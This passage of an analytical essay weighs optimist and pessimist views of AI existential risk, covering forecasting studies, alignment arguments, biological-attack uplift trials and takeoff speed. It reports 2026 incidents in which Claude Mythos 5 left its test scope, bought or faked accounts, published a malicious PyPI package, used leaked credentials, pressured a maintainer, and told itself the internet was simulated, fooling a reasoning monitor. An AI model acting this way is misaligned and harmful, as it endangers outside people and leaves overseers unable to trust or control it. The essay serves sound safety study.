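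Questions with better scores covered some of what the balance would reveal. Zoe, a pessimist, thought that an AI evading shutdown might need to hack into other hardware, which she expected to be hard. If defenders could reliably prevent that, the study's best question would be less likely to get an alarming answer. Another question was whether a developer would try to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power, which included autonomous hacking. That question was expected to remove 2.01% of the median pair's disagreement. Vincent went further, writing that an AI with superhuman skill at exploiting unknown software flaws, some degree of agency and the ability to copy itself "already seems incredibly destructive". Anyone who thinks this should care a great deal about whether defenders can keep such an AI out.

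Ten minutes is also very little time for a judgment of this kind, and the answers to one question changed when participants had an hour. The question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. If this happened, the median pessimist put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. With more time, the event went from raising the median pessimist's estimate of the risk to lowering it. Individual answers to the one-hour version ranged from 6% to 90%. The cyber question had no one-hour version.

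Nor did anyone say directly what they would believe if the attacks did not happen. The researchers worked that figure out from the other three:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on careful answers. If a hurried participant repeats her overall estimate as her estimate for "yes", the formula returns the same number for "no" and the question scores zero. We can't tell from the score whether she considered the question and found it irrelevant or gave it little thought. This is a particular problem here because the study never asked about a lasting advantage for defenders, which might reassure people more than a few bad attacks would alarm them.

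The median also doesn't show that some people would have changed their minds. Only eight pessimists and ten optimists answered the cyber question. If the attacks happened, two pessimists would have become more worried, three would have become less worried, and three would not have changed their minds. Four optimists would have become more worried, and six would not have changed their minds. So half of those who answered thought the question had some bearing on existential risk, though the pessimists disagreed about the direction.

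Even so, the cyberattack question was not the best one for narrowing the gap within any of the 121 pairs. The question about dangerous abilities, counting both its versions, was the best for 49. The researchers also randomly resampled their small sample many times to see which rankings were stable. The pessimists' top two questions stayed near the top, but much of the optimists' ranking was noise. The difference between 30th place and 25th therefore means nothing. But for the median pessimist, the question about alignment researchers' views had a value of information nearly 2,000 times greater than the cyberattack question, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

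A zero is also weaker evidence against a question's importance when the best score is about 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the study that people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would bring them together, because if they had one, they would already disagree less. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay that discusses the study, adds that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of questions may leave out what matters most to each of them. The researchers also didn't ask about combinations of events. For example, people might be far more alarmed if attackers had the advantage and AI learned to copy itself than if only one of these happened.

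In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute built questions from structured interviews with experts and had eight superforecasters judge them. The questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. A cyber question written with the same care, about who controls critical systems and for how long, might well score above zero.

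The study is therefore good evidence that a few serious AI-assisted attacks by 2030 would not bring the two sides together, but weaker evidence that a settled balance would not. Still, if cyber were central to the disagreement, we would expect at least some pairs to have found it their most useful question, even in this crude form, and none did.

### Answers before 2030

Most of the questions run until 2030, and for some of them even an early "yes" would make little difference. One was whether AI would be responsible for solving an unsolved Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The median pessimist gave this a 10% chance by 2030 and the median optimist 20%.

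Neither the pessimists nor the optimists expected AI to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Their answers in 2023 suggest that if it did, their disagreement should hardly change. The median pessimist expected to put the risk at 20% after such a result, and the median optimist at 0.12%, a gap of about 20 percentage points.

The question about disabling a power-seeking AI is partly settled. The Hugging Face break-in involved autonomous hacking, which is one of the behaviors the question lists, but a "yes" also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and it isn't clear that stopping a test would count. The cyber question will stay open until the end of 2029, because a new attack could enter the ten most expensive before then.

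## Judging how hard alignment is

In the forecasting study, the median pessimist would have been far less worried if experts had accepted a theoretical solution to alignment, while the median optimist's estimate would not have changed. But people who call alignment hard may mean different things. One may think training usually gives AI systems goals nobody wanted, while another may think this seldom happens but developers won't notice when it does. Four narrower questions are easier to judge: whether training produces unintended goals, whether those goals would favor taking power, whether developers would notice, and whether they could then correct the system.

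### How four answers become one estimate

A catastrophe from misalignment requires a bad answer to all four questions, so its probability is the product of four probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier answers were bad. Someone who gives each bad answer a 90% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%, while someone who gives each a 30% chance gets 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. They differ by a factor of 3 on each question but by a factor of 81 overall, so a huge gap between two estimates doesn't require a huge disagreement on any one question.

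Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made a fairly moderate version of the pessimist case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of six steps. He gave a 65% chance that AI able to plan and act at a high level would be feasible by 2070, an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use. If all this held, he gave a 65% chance that some systems would do more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, a 40% chance that this would grow into a permanent loss of human control, and a 95% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%, or about 10% without the first two steps, which concern whether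 anyone builds such AI at all. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known pessimists, distrusts such calculations. He calls the usual mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people give each stage a middling probability and forget that if the early stages have happened, the later ones are probably more likely. For example, if training has produced goals that nobody expected, developers evidently understand their systems poorly and may be slow to notice those goals. That is a good reason to estimate the later probabilities carefully, but not to set them all near 100%. A vivid story can also make people forget how many separate things have to go wrong.

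Field's survey suggests that safety researchers and academics disagree less about what AI will be like than about whether people could stop it. On its five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 3.71 and academics 3.35 on the claim that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. The two groups were more than four times as far apart on whether we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The evidence is weak because the sample included so few safety researchers.

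### Unintended goals and the pursuit of power

Developers train a modern AI system to predict text and then adjust it so that behavior they reward becomes more likely. They don't write its goals line by line. Different goals may produce the same rewarded behavior, and training alone can't distinguish between them.

Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one in new situations, while its abilities carry over. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. It had learned to go right, and nothing in training had distinguished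 that goal from reaching the coin.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend this worry to superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception and zero-calorie sweeteners. A taste for sugar once led people to energy-rich food, but nobody looking only at the selection pressure would have predicted a demand for sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's eventual goals to be related to its training in equally unpredictable ways, and they think very few possible goals would be best served by a world with thriving humans in it.

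The argument that an AI with strange goals would be dangerous relies on instrumental convergence. An AI that cared only about proving theorems would not hate people or value power for its own sake, but it would still have reason to obtain more computers and to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Optimists think the comparison with evolution is misleading. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%, argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have far more influence over an AI than evolution had over human minds. Evolution could select genes but could not adjust what a brain learned during its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They also argue that models trained on human writing absorb human values early, before they have the abilities that would make bad values dangerous. LeCun argues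 that the wish to dominate comes from our history as a social species, not from intelligence, and that engineers don't need to build it in.

Critics of instrumental convergence stress that it applies most strongly to a system that pursues some distant goal without limit. A system whose goal is to finish a particular job and then stop would gain little from taking over the world.

Pessimists reply that understanding human values is different from acting on them. A superintelligence would know very well what people want but might not pursue it, just as people know what evolution selected them for but don't necessarily pursue that. Pessimists also argue that AI systems may not stay confined to small jobs. A company can earn more from an agent that runs a factory for years than from one that answers questions about it, so developers have a strong incentive to build systems that persistently pursue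 long-term goals.

I think neither side has shown that its answers to these first two questions describe what training normally produces. Human data gives developers a better starting point than evolution had, but the coin experiment shows that direct control over a network doesn't guarantee control over what it learns to pursue.

### Noticing and correcting mistakes

The optimist case can hold even if training doesn't work the first time. LeCun often compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers made extremely reliable through decades of refinement, not by proving it safe before building one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the argument further, saying that organizations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. In their view, an AI that pursued its instructions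 in harmful ways would fail where little was at stake, and its owners would repair or abandon it long before it controlled anything vital.

Pessimists reply that this method would fail with a sufficiently capable system. If the system had goals its developers would want to change, it could best protect those goals by behaving well during tests. We should then expect a good record in minor jobs from both an aligned system and a deceptive one.

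Yudkowsky and Soares add that some failures allow no second attempt. They compare alignment to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once something goes wrong in flight. An AI strong enough to take control would be in a situation no earlier system had been in, because its attempt would succeed. Engineers could learn from failed jet engines because they were still alive and in charge afterward.

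Optimists answer that the line between "before" and "after" may not be sharp. If abilities grow gradually, each generation's failures should resemble those of the generation before, and developers can correct them while the damage is limited. On this view, whether developers can correct failures depends heavily on takeoff speed, and the failures of existing systems are worth studying even though none of those systems could take over.

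### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models were doing a common exercise, finding a hidden piece of data on a practice network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. To register an email address, the model needed a phone number, so it tried to buy one with payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for it. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service and opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It then published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

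Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its view after re-running the model from points within the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the preceding task, and they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

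AISI also had an incident in July, during a test with internet access deliberately enabled. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused, according to AISI's account, quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

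AISI's researchers then replayed the attack in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. Just before the attack, the researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

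One study tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
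| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 all came after Mythos 5, so Anthropic's models seem to have improved greatly. But the newer models also suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better alignment and how much is better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring either, since a more capable model might have overcome the obstacles that stopped it. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also difficult to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

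In Anthropic's own reconstruction of its PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. The tests differed, and Anthropic's task could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Still, when results from two reasonable tests of the same models differ by a factor of 30 or more, neither is strong evidence of how the models would behave in ordinary use.

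### How each side reads them

Several facts about the incidents fit the optimist view. The developer's usual safeguards were off, and the models had been told to attack something. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents tested by AISI under these conditions went after real targets. Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that a model had pursued goals beyond its exercise, coordinated with other agents or hidden what it had done. The investigations also illustrate Belrose and Pope's point about control. Researchers many times returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it acted, changed one fact and saw what happened, which is impossible with a human suspect. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, so trial and error helped in this case.

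Pessimists can point out that Mythos 5 could recognize in its answers that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out, so learning human values from human data had not been enough. Its search for money, a phone number and an email account also looks like small-scale instrumental convergence, since the model sought these resources only because they would help it complete a puzzle. And Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

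This evidence favors the pessimists on whether developers would notice problems. A developer with full access to its own model at first misjudged why the model had acted as it did, and didn't find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. The incidents weakly favor the optimists on whether unintended goals lead to taking power. The models acted recklessly to finish their tasks, but they kept to those tasks. This support is weak because systems with modest abilities might do the same whichever side is right about more capable ones.

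METR reached a similar judgment about Anthropic's models as a whole. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They thought the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

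Anthropic's claims show some of the same weakness. Its *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behavior generally, but only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if they did. The report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

An optimist and a pessimist could both accept METR's conclusion. The optimist would expect developers to use the time that limited capabilities give them, as they have with biased reasoning. The pessimist would expect the main reason for the low risk to disappear as capabilities grow, and Anthropic acknowledges that improving its monitoring becomes harder as models advance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws the same distinction when judging the company. He considers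 Anthropic's failings fixable if safety mainly requires care and competent operations, but thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

### What a win for cyber defenders would leave

If defenders won and AI systems could no longer break into well-protected networks, the first two questions about alignment would be almost unaffected, because secure networks don't change what training produces. A misaligned system might not need to break in, because its owner had already given it access or because it could get people to act for it.

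An AI that works through people has to persuade them, and experiments have found that AI can match or exceed people at persuasion. It might convince an employee to approve a change, share a password or run a program. The security records would then show an authorized person doing something they were allowed to do, and even bug-free software would not prevent this.

However, getting people to commit sabotage is much harder than changing their opinions. An engineer's training and career give her reason to be suspicious of a strange request to bypass a safeguard. Mythos 5's fake accounts failed to persuade a maintainer of an open-source project. A system that could approach thousands of people would need to persuade only one, but any of them could report it.

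AI overseers can be misled as well. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. If companies rely on AI to supervise AI, a misaligned system may not have to persuade any humans.

The best optimist reply is that secure systems still limit what an AI can do with its access. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend established methods such as giving each system only the permissions its job requires. An employee persuaded by an AI can hand over only what that employee controls, and a company can require two people to approve anything dangerous. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar argues that the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Anthropic's experience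 partly supports him. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior seen in the four incidents, and the company believes that none of them would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

This is a strong reply for AI systems not much more capable than today's, and a pessimist who accepts it should become more hopeful about correcting a misaligned system in time. It is weaker if companies find the limits too burdensome. An agent that must ask permission for everything saves its owner little work, so there will be pressure to give it more freedom, especially after a long period without accidents. For a system far more capable than its overseers, the reply holds only if they can still recognize which actions are dangerous.

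### What would change each side's mind

Optimists should raise their estimates of how hard alignment is if a model pursued a goal nobody had given it, concealed this from its developers, and kept the goal after they tried to train it away. The evidence would be strongest if this happened in ordinary use with the usual safeguards on, because test conditions could not then explain the behavior. A similar failure in a model trained specifically to prevent it would also be strong evidence against the idea that trial and error is working.

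Pessimists should lower their estimates of how hard alignment is if developers could correctly predict, before release, the situations in which a new model would misbehave. The predictions would have to hold up in actual use over several generations of increasingly capable systems. Falling rates of misbehavior would also be much stronger evidence if the models could not tell that they were being tested.

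Yudkowsky and Soares would probably remain unconvinced even then, since they expect the decisive failure to come only when a system is strong enough to succeed. To change their minds, researchers might have to identify a model's goals from its internal workings rather than its behavior, and show that the method still works on systems more capable than the researchers are.

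## Judging how much AI helps biological attackers

A model that does exactly what its user asks can still contribute to a catastrophe if the user wants to start an epidemic. People arguing about this danger often merge three questions: how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success, how many people could attempt an attack with its help, and how bad the worst outcome could be.

The number of possible attackers and each one's chance of success determine how often attacks succeed, so they matter most for the risk of mass death. The risk of extinction also depends on how deadly the worst possible attack could be. If no biological attack could kill everyone, making attacks a hundred times more common would cause far more disasters but would not cause extinction.

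Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the chance of a successful attack to 1% a year. If one success in a hundred killed everyone, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 0.7%. If only one in a million did, it would be about 0.00007%. If we learned that AI helps attackers twice as much as we thought, both figures would roughly double, but the first would still be about ten thousand times the second.

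### Novices in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on the chance of success comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants had safety training but no instruction in the work itself. Three of their five tasks used a harmless virus to model the core steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

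Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

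The rest of the data suggest that AI helped a little. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. It therefore looks unlikely that these models made these novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

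Optimists who think practical skill is the main barrier can find support in how the participants worked. The models often got details wrong in the task that required the most design, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But growing cells is supposed to depend on skills people learn from a mentor, and more than half the internet group did it without one.

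A trial of mid-2025 models can't measure how much later ones help. Newer models may make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and people are getting better at using them. The need for manual skill may also shrink. *Risky Business*, a review of trends by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes automated laboratories that remove the need for years of hands-on training, and suggests that AI could run research without people within a decade. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But their trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because they supplied the laboratory and materials and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into a complete project.

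The result did change some minds. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

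Their estimates also moved closer together, which hardly happened in the long debates about existential catastrophe. We can't attribute all of the convergence to the trial, because the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions. Still, experiments can help settle a dispute about what novices can do in a laboratory. If a repeat with newer models found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 0.7%. A fivefold increase in success would only about double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also requires an accident or somebody who wants to cause one.

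### Newer models and trained users

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could help people make known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could help them make new ones. CB-1 mostly concerns how many people could attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, while CB-2 also concerns how bad the worst attack could be.

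Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic reasoned that the model shared several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 that limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. In November the company decided that the more capable Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

These judgments don't contradict the trial, because the models are more than a year newer and Anthropic tests how much they help experts as well as novices. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes test results that show both considerable help and clear limits. Thirteen of 16 participants in one biology exercise said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus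 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Each model scores somewhat higher than the last, and he wants Anthropic to say what score would count as crossing the threshold. According to its risk report, Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 threshold by August, which makes it harder to compare verdicts over time.

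His concern is reasonable because the remaining weaknesses may disappear abruptly. A model that saves experts weeks of reading but misjudges which ideas will work is of limited use to an attacker. If a later model, or a better way of using the same one, corrected that misjudgment, the time savings would suddenly matter much more, even though scores could have risen only slowly until then.

The public evidence is also weakest for trained users. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, but a trained biologist already has the skills the novices lacked and can recognize a bad answer. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). This shows that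 novices aren't the only users to worry about, though it doesn't show that the scientists intended an attack or that Claude helped them much.

### From laboratory help to epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity forecast the yearly risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. If the yearly probability stays at p, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10. At 1.5% a year, for example, it is 14%.

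| What the experts supposed | Median chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (baseline) | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The baseline is the experts' ordinary forecast for 2028, so it already includes any help they expected from AI by then. The ten-year figures are only a rough guide, since both AI and defenses will change in that time.

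Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used o3, among other models, and it did not help novices much in the lab. Its test result therefore does not show that the risk had risen to 1.5% a year. The experts probably overestimated how much practical ability the test measured.

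Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks by lone individuals and very small groups. He estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, what fraction of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. He then supposes that AI teaches another 10% of science graduates to make such a virus and helps attackers with planning. Under these assumptions, the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%.

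In Righetti's model, AI help increases the number of people capable of an attack elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, largely because he thinks the newly capable people are much less likely to try than the specialists who could already do it. His figures are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% a year with AI help. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of 0.6% with AI help and 0.1% without it.

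Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. AI that also helped attackers find new viruses would raise his estimate of expected deaths from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. A 1% yearly chance of such a disaster is reason enough for strong precautions. But 10 million people are just over 0.1% of humanity, so someone could accept all of these estimates and still put the chance of extinction close to zero.

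### The difficulty of killing everyone

Many optimists in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave low estimates because they thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Gus, for example, thought an engineered virus could well kill 60% of humanity but was unlikely to kill 99.99%, roughly what it would take to bring the population below the study's threshold of one million.

The optimists pointed to how widely people are scattered. Claire cited Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 in northern Canada that can be reached only by air or sea. Ike noted that about three-quarters of people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level. If only they survived, more than seven million people would remain. Ike also expected news of an attack to travel fast enough for some people to isolate themselves. Gus added that even if someone invented a way to kill everyone, somebody would still have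 to carry it out before people could respond.

These are strong arguments against extinction by a human attacker. An epidemic spreads through contact, which people reduce when they are frightened, and a terrorist group has no obvious way to reach the communities that an epidemic misses. The arguments are less conclusive about permanent collapse, because seven million scattered survivors would still have to rebuild. But the study counts a collapse as existential only if the survivors fail to recover within a million years.

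The pessimists mostly replied by describing a different attacker. Pascal imagined an AI that spends years building the economy and winning public favor, until few people live in inaccessible places and it knows where to find all those who do. Riley expected that a sufficiently advanced civilization would need little effort to cause extinction if it didn't care about the consequences. Ume argued that a superintelligence could try many methods at once, including some no human has thought of, so our failure to imagine a method should not reassure us much.

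In one of their video calls, another pessimist, Wesley, asked an optimist, Blake, whether he would still rely on humans being hard to kill if an alien species arrived that was far more intelligent than humans and needed an atmosphere we couldn't breathe. If he would, they disagreed about human resilience, and if he wouldn't, about whether AI would ever resemble such a species. Blake said he didn't discount either possibility.

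Wesley's question shows why the two sides often argue about different things. The optimists' claim that no plague released by a terrorist would kill everyone is compatible with the pessimists' claim that an AI far more capable than us could. The pessimists' case then depends on such an AI existing and having that goal. It therefore rests mainly on alignment and takeoff speed, even if the weapon is biological, and evidence about novices in laboratories has little bearing on it.

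Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a disaster in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median pessimist gave this a 32% chance and the median optimist 1%. Their estimates for existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%. The pessimists' estimate was about 170 times the optimists' for existential catastrophe, but only 32 times for the lesser disaster. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains some of the disagreement, but most pessimists and optimists would still disagree widely without it.

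### What a settled cyber balance would change

If cyber defenders won, biological attackers would find it much harder to steal the most capable models or use someone else's access to them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model sold in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to biomedical organizations that apply for it. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without either set of safeguards. An attacker might also break into an approved organization and use its access to Mythos.

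However, attackers can bypass safeguards without breaking into anything. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives help it is supposed to refuse, and it can work on a perfectly secure server. An approved user can also misuse the access a developer granted. Even if defenders won the cyber contest, developers would still have to decide which biology requests to block, weighing these dangers against the needs of ordinary scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of requests that Fable 5's biology safeguards blocked by about 85%, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, but it continued to block risky areas such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

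The Forecasting Research Institute's figures give a rough upper limit on how much the cyber outcome could change biological risk. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make a known virus, the experts thought that keeping model weights private, preventing jailbreaks and screening DNA orders would together reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. If all of these measures worked when cyber defenders won and all of them failed when attackers won, the difference would be 0.85 percentage points a year, or about eight points over a decade. The real difference is probably much smaller, because each measure also depends on things other than computer security.

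A defensive advantage in cybersecurity can prevent the theft of private model weights, but it can't stop people from removing the safeguards on open-weight models they have already downloaded. Companies that make DNA to order can check who their customers are and whether an order looks dangerous. Hackers might tamper with those checks if attackers had the advantage, but a secure network doesn't make a company screen its orders. The experts' forecast assumed that major economies would require screening by law.

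Laboratory skill would remain a barrier to biological attacks whether cyber offense or defense had the advantage, at least until automation removed the need for it. Vaccines and other medical defenses would still depend mainly on research, factories and public trust. Regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and faster development would save lives whether or not hospitals could keep hackers out. If cyber offense had the advantage, hackers might disrupt vaccine production or hospitals during an epidemic and make it deadlier, though the epidemic would still be very far from killing everyone.

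The cyber outcome matters more to pessimists like Vincent, whose extinction scenario starts with an AI that hacks its way to more computing power and then manipulates people into helping it get biological weapons. If cyber defenses kept the AI out, it would lose its easiest way to get more computing power. But those defenses would reassure Vincent only if no single AI system could get far ahead of those defending against it.

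## Judging how fast AI would improve

Whether one AI system could pull far ahead of the rest depends largely on how fast AI improves. People arguing about this often call progress "fast" or "slow" without saying whether they mean when AI will match human experts, how quickly it will improve after that, or how soon it will change the economy.

### Arrival, improvement and spread

Imagine two researchers who both expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2028. One expects this AI to design a better successor within months, and the successor to design another even faster, so that by 2030 AI is far beyond any person. The other expects the easy discoveries to run out, and thinks AI in 2040 will be better than in 2028 but not unrecognizably better. They agree about when AI will match the best researchers but disagree about takeoff speed, which is how fast it will improve after that. They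 might also agree about takeoff speed but disagree about how fast AI would spread, if one thought companies would hand over their work to it at once and the other thought reorganizing would take decades.

Optimists and pessimists often disagree about timing too. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median pessimist expected AI to displace humans by 2045 and the median optimist by 2450. But agreeing on a date would not settle what happens afterward. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took new evidence from Anthropic as a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research soon, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to then keep accelerating to superintelligence.

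### A model of the feedback loop

The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. But discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out, so this loop may speed up or slow down.

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of computers, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that

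S = R^r

The exponent r measures how much S increases with more research. Doubling the total amount of research doubles S if r is 1, but raises it by only 41% if r is 0.5.

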